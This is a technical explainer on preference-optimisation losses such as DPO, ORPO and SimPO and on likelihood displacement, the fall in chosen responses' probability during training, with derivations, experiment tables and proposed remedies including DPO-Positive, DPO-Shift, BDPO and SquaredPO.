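Although Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to make a separate SFT stage unnecessary, Meng and colleagues found that it did better when they started it from an SFT checkpoint. Their checkpoints had learned from UltraChat, a separate dataset of about 200,000 conversations, so the improvement could have come from the extra data. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed this difference by using UltraFeedback for both stages. They tuned each method separately on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

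| Starting model | Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | SFT only | 6.7% |
| Pretrained | ORPO | 14.8% |
| After SFT | ORPO | 13.4% |
| After SFT | Odds-ratio term only | 24.1% |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4% |

With the same data, an SFT stage did not help ORPO as long as the SFT term stayed in the loss. Dropping the term after that stage raised the score by more than ten points. Gorbatovski and colleagues had suspected that it was redundant, because the odds-ratio term can be rearranged as

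−log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log [ p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w) ]

and the first piece is the SFT loss. The redundancy is only partial, however. The last piece offsets some of the first, and the sum depends only on the ratio of the odds, so both responses can become less likely without increasing it. A plain contrast of log-probabilities splits in a similar way, into −log p_w + log(p_w + p_l).

Removing the SFT term also removes the anchor to the data. The best run without it used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one twentieth of the rate that worked best for ORPO from the pretrained model, so small updates again had to limit how far the model moved. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted win rates against KL divergence from a reference model, the odds-ratio methods did not start near zero divergence, even at high β. The researchers attribute this to the lack of an explicit constraint keeping the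 model close to the reference.

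## Why do chosen responses become less likely?

At the strongest setting that Hong and colleagues tried, ORPO made both chosen and rejected responses less likely. Researchers have often reported the same result with DPO, which has no SFT term. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the preference loss, and they also use the term for a single pair. Displacement differs from the ranking errors that Chen et al. studied because the chosen response often remains more likely than the rejected one, even as both become less likely.

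The first reports came in early 2024. In February, Pal and colleagues linked the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood to pairs whose responses differ by only a few tokens. In April, a group led by Rafailov, DPO's first author, attributed it to the SFT that usually comes before DPO. The same month, Tajwar and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of held-out responses in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). According to Razin and colleagues, Tajwar's group blamed similar responses, limited model capacity and training on many pairs.

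Tajwar and colleagues also found that lowering the probability of rejected responses is useful. On UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback, DPO improved the score from a separate "gold" reward model more than training on chosen responses alone did. Simply removing the downward push on rejected responses would therefore lose some of that improvement.

### Why some fall is expected

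Suppose that both responses in every pair are samples from the reference model. Their average log-ratio is then

E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π ), with y sampled from π_ref

This is the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, the opposite direction to the RLHF penalty. The right-hand side is never positive and is zero only if the model hasn't changed. Any training that changes the model therefore makes samples from the old model less likely on average.

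The identity covers chosen and rejected responses together, so the chosen ones can still rise if the rejected ones fall by more. Let G be the average log-ratio of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. Then

average log-ratio of chosen responses = G/2 − KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The chosen responses fall when the divergence is larger than half the gap.

This can happen even if training reaches DPO's exact optimum. In the three-response example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only A earns a reward. Suppose we draw both responses in each pair independently from that model, and labelers choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The average log-ratios at the optimum are:

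| Responses | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −0.005 | −3.15 |
| Rejected | −0.24 | −5.46 |
| All | −0.12 | −4.31 |

With β = 1, the log-probability of the chosen responses barely changes. With β = 0.1, it falls by more than three nats on average, although nothing has gone wrong. In a quarter of the pairs, neither response is A, so the chosen response is one that the optimal model almost never gives. Labelers also sometimes prefer B or C to A. A chosen response was only preferred to one alternative, so a model that has learned to give the best answer should make many chosen responses less likely.

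The identity doesn't apply to responses from other sources, such as the answers in UltraFeedback, which come from many models. But SFT on the chosen responses brings the reference model closer to their distribution. If the two matched exactly, the identity would hold for the chosen responses alone, and they would have to become less likely on average. Ren and Sutherland (2024) confirmed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the drop is worse when SFT runs longer before DPO. SFT isn't necessary for the drop, though, since Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped it.

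### One prompt and one token

To rule out the earlier explanations, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt and two single-token responses. They used Persona, a dataset of statements with which the model must agree or disagree. Each model first had one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, followed by DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

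| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo, 1 billion | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes and its variants; a variant of No |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma, 2 billion | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah; variants of No |
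| Llama 3, 8 billion | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; variants of Sure |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The largest fall in a chosen response's probability is among the least worrying, because when Llama 3 almost stopped answering "Yes", the notable gains went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. But training OLMo and Gemma to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

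The experiments gave similar results with IPO and with models that had not had SFT. They show that displacement can occur with a small dataset and short responses. They don't show how common it is in ordinary training, which rarely repeats the same pair so many times.

### How lowering one response can lower another

A DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but both changes act on the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small update on one pair, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

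‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

The first term is the effect of raising the chosen response's likelihood, and it cannot be negative. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected response's likelihood. It contains the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when they are long and point in similar directions. If the gradients are nearly orthogonal, the inner product is near zero and the chosen response becomes more likely. If the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen response's and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the inner product is 1.2‖g_w‖², and the chosen response becomes less likely.

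Razin and colleagues worked out what makes the gradients align. A language model converts the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary also has a vector, W_z, called its unembedding. The inner product of h and W_z is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To simplify the analysis, Razin and colleagues treated each hidden embedding as a free parameter and ignored the network that produces it.

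Training on a pair of single tokens then moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. The logit of any token z outside the pair changes in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩, so it can rise if W_z is similar to the difference W_w − W_l, even if W_z isn't similar to W_w itself.

As a simplified example, suppose that unembeddings have one dimension, which measures how affirmative a token is. "Yes" has the value 2, "No" has −1 and "Never" has −2. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves h by −1 − (−2) = +1, in the affirmative direction. From the starting probabilities below, one such step has this effect:

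| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | +2 | 10% | 69.8% |
| No | −1 | −1 | 85% | 29.5% |
| Never | −2 | −2 | 5% | 0.6% |

The preference loss has fallen because "No" went from 17 to 46 times as likely as "Never", but the model now usually answers "Yes".

Real unembeddings have many dimensions, and training also changes them, which pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues proved that two quantities counteract this effect. One is the inner product of the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings. The other is how well the remaining tokens' unembeddings align with the difference W_w − W_l, with more weight on likely tokens. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, subtracting their unembeddings removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

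### A score for similar pairs

In longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at each position. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H_l the corresponding sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

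The CHES score resembles the expression for the change in log-probability with its sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. The exact expression multiplies the inner product for each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to one, so CHES is an approximation whose usefulness depends on how well it predicts displacement.

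The score is negative when the two sums are at right angles, zero when they are identical, and positive when H_l points in the same direction as H_w but is longer. Positive scores are common when the rejected response has more tokens, because current models tend to produce hidden embeddings with positive inner products. For Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of them were positive. To remove the effect of length, Razin and colleagues also define a version that divides each sum by the number of tokens in its response.

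They tested the original score by sorting a dataset's pairs by score and taking 512 pairs around each of five points, from the lowest score to the highest. They then trained a model with DPO on each subset. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by how far the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, for every model. Training on the highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely.

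Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed, and the inner product of the responses' last hidden embeddings both failed the same test. When Razin and colleagues sorted pairs by either measure, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset. Displacement depends strongly on which pairs a dataset contains, but counting the words that two responses share doesn't identify the harmful pairs. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses, so this test doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of length.

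### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland offer a different explanation, based on how softmax redistributes probability. Suppose a gradient step acts directly on the logits and only lowers the log-probability of the rejected token. The logit of every other token then rises in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely token gains the most probability, often while all the others lose some. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

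The example below has four possible tokens and a step size of one. The third column applies only the downward push on the rejected token, while the last also applies the upward push on the chosen one:

| Token | Before | Downward push only | Both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80.3% | 52.3% |
| Chosen | 20% | 13.9% | 40.7% |
| Other | 9% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

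If training only pushes down the rejected token, that token loses less than one percentage point of probability, but the chosen token loses six because the most likely token gains ten. The effect is stronger when the model is already confident and when the rejected token is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland argue that this makes DPO vulnerable when the preference pairs come from people or other models, since both responses may be unlikely under the model being trained.

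They tested the idea with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of the dataset's responses and several others, including rephrasings the models never saw in training. During DPO, the chosen responses became less likely. The likelihood of their rephrasings fell faster, and that of the rejected responses' rephrasings fell faster still.

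Ren and Sutherland looked for where the probability had gone by recording the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The average total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90. The rise fits the squeezing effect, but the most likely tokens at successive positions don't form an answer the model would write, because each is predicted from the chosen response's preceding words. The measurement therefore shows that the model became more confident, but not which answers became more likely. Eight passes is also much longer than a typical DPO run.

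Razin and colleagues object that the squeezing argument considers only half of the update, the downward push on the rejected token. In the last column of the table, the upward push on the chosen token cancels the downward push's effect on the other logits, so only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change, and the chosen token's probability doubles. They proved that the chosen token never becomes less likely if the hidden embeddings are fixed and training uses one pair of single tokens. Ren and Sutherland had analysed squeezing in essentially this setting.

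The objection shows that squeezing can't explain displacement in the simplest case, but it is less decisive for long responses. Once two responses differ, the upward and downward pushes apply to predictions that follow different text, so they need not cancel in the same way. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when both pushes act on whole sequences, and they consider Razin and colleagues' conclusions consistent with their own.

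Later work has connected the two explanations. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses reinforcement learning with a model that treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, as Razin and colleagues did, and notes that earlier work used the same model to analyse squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon. It attributes the fall in the probability of chosen responses to the downward push on rejected ones, which makes prediction errors grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

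The explanations still differ over which pairs lower the probability of chosen responses the most. According to CHES, these are pairs with similar responses, whereas the squeezing argument implies that they are pairs whose rejected response already has a low probability under the model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, supports the second view. It argues that squeezing comes from "easy negatives", for which the loss is already small but DPO often fails to shrink the rejected response's gradient enough. Razin and colleagues compared CHES only with other measures of similarity, so their test doesn't show whether the rejected response's probability would also have predicted displacement.

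Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out another imbalance. A log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so a model can keep reducing the DPO loss just by making the rejected response less likely. A chosen response with a log-probability of −60 can gain at most 60 nats. With β = 0.01, a pair keeps a substantial weight until the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown by hundreds of nats, so most of that growth has to come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability.

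Cho and colleagues also argue that the logarithm's steep slope near zero makes the rejected response dominate training. The gradient with respect to the probability is steep there, but a language model learns by changing logits, and the gradient with respect to those stays bounded. The imbalance explains why rejected responses can fall so far, but not why chosen responses fall with them, unless the two are connected in some other way.

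### Spillover between pairs

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that training on one pair can affect responses in other pairs. They first showed that if a DPO update changed only the responses in the data, each according to its own comparisons, a chosen response that had won its only comparison would always become more likely. One gradient step on a single pair followed this prediction. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely and most others barely changed, although a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. After one step on many pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to updates for one response also affecting others with similar meanings.

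The single-pair result from Kim and colleagues is compatible with the single-prompt experiments by Razin and colleagues, in which the chosen token became less likely. When a model trains on one pair alone, whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely depends on how its gradient compares with that of the rejected response. Kim and colleagues took only one step, while Razin and colleagues trained for longer and selected the tokens from a small set of close alternatives and opposites.

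Razin and colleagues also analysed how training on additional prompts affects a chosen token's probability when responses are single tokens. If one prompt's chosen token is another prompt's rejected token, training on the second pair lowers its probability. Pairs that don't conflict can also lower it. Training on "Sure" for one prompt tends to make "Sure" more likely for others, because the hidden embeddings of different prompts usually have positive inner products. The probability that "Sure" gains may come from another prompt's chosen token.

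Displacement also occurs on data the model has not trained on. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback with DPO. On the held-out test set, the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell, although some individual responses became more likely.

Before DPO training, the inner product of the gradients g_w and g_l was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs, so making the rejected response less likely would usually make the chosen one less likely too. But a chosen response would become less likely overall only if the inner product also exceeded ‖g_w‖², so the share that would fall could be smaller than 71.4%.

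Yang and colleagues attribute the alignment to the way UltraFeedback was made, with several models answering the same prompt. In one pair, the chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another, both responses are "Female." The problem comes from responses that are similar but not identical, because identical responses have equal gradients and the update cancels.

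### Does a reference model prevent it?

DPO's reference model doesn't prevent displacement, because it only changes the positive weight on each pair. For a single pair, the weight scales the change in the chosen response's log-probability but can't turn a fall into a rise. Any reference terms are constants, so Razin and colleagues' analysis covers every loss that depends on log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), including DPO, IPO and SLiC. The reference model can still affect the result by changing which pairs have the most weight. IPO's fixed target gap may also limit how far the chosen response's log-probability falls.

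With SimPO's length normalisation, an update on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖²/|y_w| − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩/|y_l|

Length normalisation reduces the downward push on the chosen response's likelihood when the rejected response is longer, so it should help with many pairs that have high CHES scores. It makes a fall more likely when the rejected response is shorter, and makes no difference when the lengths are equal. The target margin γ has a clearer effect. A larger γ keeps each pair's weight high for longer, which may explain why Meng and colleagues saw the average likelihood of chosen responses fall as they raised it.

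ORPO's SFT term pushes the chosen response up regardless of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues showed that adding an SFT term with weight λ to a preference loss adds λ‖g_w‖² to the change in the chosen response's log-probability. They left ORPO itself to future work, but its gradient allows a similar calculation. Suppose the two responses have the same length and ORPO's per-token probability p is 0.5 for each. For the chosen response to fall, the inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ must be larger than ‖g_w‖² by the following factor:

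| Loss | Factor |
|---|---|
| DPO, SimPO, and IPO below its target gap | 1 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 11 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.5 | 3 |
| ORPO, λ = 1.0 | 2 |

The order agrees with Hong and colleagues' results for Mistral, in which the chosen responses became less likely only at the largest λ. The factors apply to one pair in isolation, so training on other pairs could make a chosen response less likely even when training on its own pair makes it more likely.

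## Where does the lost probability go, and can it be stopped?

A model's probabilities for all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. This is harmless if those responses are as good as the chosen one, but not if they are much worse or are text that was unlikely under both the dataset and the starting model.

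When the two responses in a pair are long, they have almost no probability to lose. The concern, Cho and colleagues argue, is that training probably also lowers the probability of similar responses, which together can account for much of what the model writes.

The tokens that gain probability can also change during training. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after five updates. After 25 updates, most of the probability had moved to " no" (lower case, with a leading space), which had gained 0.90. When they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the early gains in some runs went to "Perhaps", "Maybe", "Never" or "No", but by the 25th update variants of "Sure" had replaced them among the main gainers. The harmful shift was temporary because training repeated the same pair 100 times. An ordinary run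 uses each pair only a few times, so it could end before the shift reverses.

### Responses missing from the data

DPO's loss doesn't rule out a harmful destination. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, a different group from the one behind CPO, showed this with three possible responses and a single preference pair:

| Response | Reference model | One DPO solution | RLHF solution |
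|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rejected | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Not in the data | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the model gives the chosen response probability a and the rejected one probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is zero whenever b is zero, however small a is. RLHF cannot produce the DPO solution in the table, because the RLHF optimum gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model.

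Xu and colleagues also proved that any model RLHF can produce by fitting a reward model to the pairs and then fully optimising against it minimises the DPO loss. However, RLHF cannot produce some of the models that minimise the DPO loss. DPO can therefore reproduce a reward model's errors and add others.

The example shows a result that the loss permits, but training may not produce it. The example also gives one response a reference probability of exactly zero, while DPO's derivation assumes that every reference probability is positive. To test whether training leads to such results, the researchers used small neural networks with eight prompts and eight responses, and a dataset that compared only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept the trained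 model from exploiting the error.

The same paper reports that DPO failed with a real language model. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama, with 34 billion parameters, on correct and incorrect solutions to competitive programming problems. For each test problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO solved none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing many meaningless snippets of code. Both responses in each training pair were real programs, so these snippets resembled neither the chosen nor the rejected ones.

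Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback and tracked log(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), the log of the pair's total probability. It fell steadily under DPO, so some other responses must have gained probability. The measurement doesn't identify those responses, and some may have been good answers. The model was also trained far more than in a normal run, with 100 passes over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

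### A model trained to refuse that refused less

To find out whether the gains go to good or bad responses, researchers need a task in which the two are easy to tell apart. Razin and colleagues chose refusals because they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which developers give further safety training to a model that already refuses most unsafe requests.

They started with 450 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and dropped 15 that lacked the human-labelled responses needed for a later comparison. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model classified each as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a response that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one, although choosing at random gave similar results. About 370 prompts went into the training set and the rest into a test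 set.

The researchers then trained each model with DPO for one pass, with β = 0.1 and 32 pairs per update, which comes to about 12 updates. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell sharply:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion, instruction-tuned | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The drops on the test prompts were similar. Safety training often gives up some refusals to make a model more helpful, but this dataset never rewarded a model for complying when it could have refused.

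This happened because the models already refused most requests, so both responses in the pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then trained the models to prefer one refusal over a very similar one, and the chosen refusals became less likely along with the rejected ones. Probability moved to responses that complied, much as it had moved to "Yes" in training to prefer "No" over "Never".

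Razin and colleagues checked this by training on each kind of matched pair separately. Training on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, which supports the explanation. Training on pairs of compliant responses also lowered it, but this result is less informative because DPO was directly promoting a compliant response.

The learning rate probably made the damage worse. Razin and colleagues tried five values and kept the largest at which the loss still fell, 5 × 10⁻⁶, the same high rate Hong and colleagues used for DPO. The experiment therefore shows how harmful displacement can be, but not how often it does this much harm at lower learning rates. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models.

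### Choosing pairs that differ

If pairs of similar responses cause the damage, removing them should prevent it. Razin and colleagues ranked the refusal pairs by the length-normalised version of CHES, their measure of how similarly a model represents two responses internally. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses tended to score higher than mixed pairs. The researchers kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs and trained again with the same learning rate.

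Filtering prevented the drop in refusals. Training on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. The comparison was fair in that the researchers tried three weights for the SFT term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate. However, the filtered run was shorter, because the filtered set had only about 18 pairs, fewer than a single batch. This could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose.

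Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. A third option was to train on human-labelled responses from many different models, always pairing a refusal with a compliant response. This made the chosen responses more likely and avoided the drop without filtering, though the learning rate was a fifth as large.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows what filtering can cost. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on SafeRLHF, a dataset whose labels cover both safety and helpfulness. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Each of the first four DPO rows below adds a change to the row above it:

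| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on new samples | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

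Removing pairs with matching safety labels greatly improved safety, as the refusal experiment would suggest, although Xu and colleagues credit the removal of noisy and controversial pairs and did not track likelihoods here. But removing the pairs of two safe responses lowered helpfulness by more than five points, because those pairs had taught the model which safe answers were more useful. Filtering works well when the model has to learn a coarse distinction, such as refusing versus complying. For finer preferences, the model may need to learn from the similar pairs that filtering removes.

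The row for four rounds of DPO is also evidence about whether on-policy data prevents displacement. The refusal experiment trained the model on its own responses and failed badly. Xu and colleagues also used the model's own responses, but in each round they drew new ones, labelled them with a reward model and made the latest model the new reference. This probably worked better partly because, if a model starts to comply with unsafe requests, its compliant answers appear in the next round's pairs and training can make them less likely. Repeated rounds weren't enough for the programming problems, where DPO with new samples solved only 3.2%.

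### Supporting the chosen response

The other remedies change the loss. The DPO loss is −log σ(β·d_w − β·d_l), where d_w and d_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. It stays the same when both log-ratios fall by the same amount, but most of these remedies penalise such a fall.

The simplest adds an SFT term with weight α:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y_w|x)

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a loss of this kind over several rounds of training. On GSM8K, ordinary DPO brought a Llama 2 70B chat model to 61.8% accuracy. One round with the added SFT term reached 73.1% when the model had first been trained with SFT on the chosen solutions, and 74.8% with twice as much data. Both of these runs also changed something else, so the SFT term can't be credited with the whole gain of 11 to 13 points.

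*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found instead that adding the SFT term made results worse. It trained models to solve mathematics problems over several turns, with new samples in each round, and performance declined after peaking in the second round. The paper suggests that the term makes the model's distribution collapse. This is plausible for repeated training, because a model that imitates its own successful solutions has less variety to learn from in the next round.

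The weight α is hard to set. DPO raises the chosen response's probability with a weight that is at most β and shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT term has a constant weight of α. Cho and colleagues point out that with the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong. It is 20 times as strong at the first update, when DPO's weight is half its maximum. In their plots of the loss for a single pair, α values of 0.1 and below left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged, and a value of 10 moved the model far from the reference.

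DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

L = −log σ( β·d_w − β·d_l − λβ · max(0, −d_w) )

While the chosen response's probability is at or above its starting level, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. Below that level, the loss penalizes each lost nat 1 + λ times as much. The added penalty acts as a soft floor and, unlike an SFT term, does not keep pushing the probability up once it reaches the starting level.

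Preventing the chosen response's probability from falling doesn't control where the rejected response's probability goes. Cho and colleagues showed this in a test with four prompts and four responses to each, two of which were compared in the data. DPO-Positive kept the chosen responses' probabilities from falling but barely raised some of them, and part of the probability taken from rejected responses went to responses absent from the data. Adding an SFT term to DPO avoided this by moving the probability to the chosen responses.

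### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Yang and colleagues proposed DPO-Shift, which multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f slightly below one:

L = −log σ( β·d_w − f·β·d_l )

An update on one pair then changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − f·⟨g_w, g_l⟩, where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. When the responses are similar, the two terms nearly cancel, so a small change in f can determine whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. If the inner product is 1.02 times ‖g_w‖², the chosen response becomes less likely under DPO (f = 1) but more likely with f = 0.95.

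Yang and colleagues proved that when the gradients point in similar directions, a smaller f raises the chosen response's probability but usually narrows the margin. In their experiments with Llama 3, lower values of f made the implicit reward less accurate on held-out pairs. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, the model scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. Scores between these settings were uneven, with f = 0.95 slightly below DPO.

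The effect on likelihood was much larger. Perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with f = 0.95. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so these are probabilities of about 5% and 22%. Yang and colleagues did not report the SFT model's perplexity, so we can't tell which of the two models stayed closer to it.

They also tried f = 1.05, and the model soon produced unreadable text, because training could then reduce the loss by making every response in the dataset less likely. If the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by s nats, the margin changes by −(1 − f)·β·s, which is negative when f is below one, zero in ordinary DPO (f = 1), and positive when f is above one.

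Bounded DPO (BDPO), from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the model can gain by lowering the rejected response. In place of the model's own probability for that response, it uses a mixture with the reference model's:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ · π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x)

The mixture probability of the rejected response can't fall below (1 − λ) times its reference probability, however unlikely the response becomes under the trained model. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, eliminating the rejected response adds only 0.07 to the margin, and any further increase has to come from raising the probability of the chosen one. For a single pair whose loss never rises during training, this lower bound also guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability. With many pairs the guarantee is weaker, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

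The two models that had the same DPO loss in an earlier example show how the three losses differ. In model 1, the chosen response had lost 5 nats and the rejected one 35. In model 2, the chosen response had gained 10 nats and the rejected one had lost 20. With β = 0.1, the expressions inside σ are:

| Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
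| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | −0.43 | 1.07 |

All three favour model 2, but only BDPO treats model 1 as worse than the starting point, where the expression is zero.

On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 with BDPO and 25.3 with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with BDPO and 72.7 with DPO. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 30.0% with BDPO, 29.0% with DPO-Positive, 27.5% with DPO and 26.9% with DPO plus an SFT term. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

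### Replacing the KL penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL divergence in DPO's original objective. They replace it with a more general penalty:

D_f( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f(t), where t = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. For many other functions, the DPO derivation still works and gives the loss −log σ(β·f′(t_w) − β·f′(t_l)), where f′ is the derivative of f.

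They then proved that the same loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. For the KL divergence, the penalty function f is t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The second objective therefore improves when the dataset's responses fall to 37% of their reference probability or less, provided that some unseen response has at least as high a reward. Such a response very probably exists, since almost every possible response is unseen. Pipano and colleagues proved that a penalty can prevent this displacement only if f has its minimum at t = 1 or above, but they did not prove that this condition is sufficient.

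Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

L = −log σ( β·d_w·exp(−d_w) − β·d_l·exp(−d_l) )

Pipano and colleagues describe this as DPO with a β that grows when a response becomes less likely, which strengthens the regularisation. The formula also suggests that training stops early. With β = 0.01, a rejected response that loses six nats adds 24 to the margin, and the pair then has practically no gradient. DPO with the same β would need a gap of about 2,400 nats to reach that margin. Raising a chosen response by more than one nat also gains nothing, because d·exp(−d) is highest at d = 1.

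They trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model to summarise Reddit posts for four passes and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the starting model's:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

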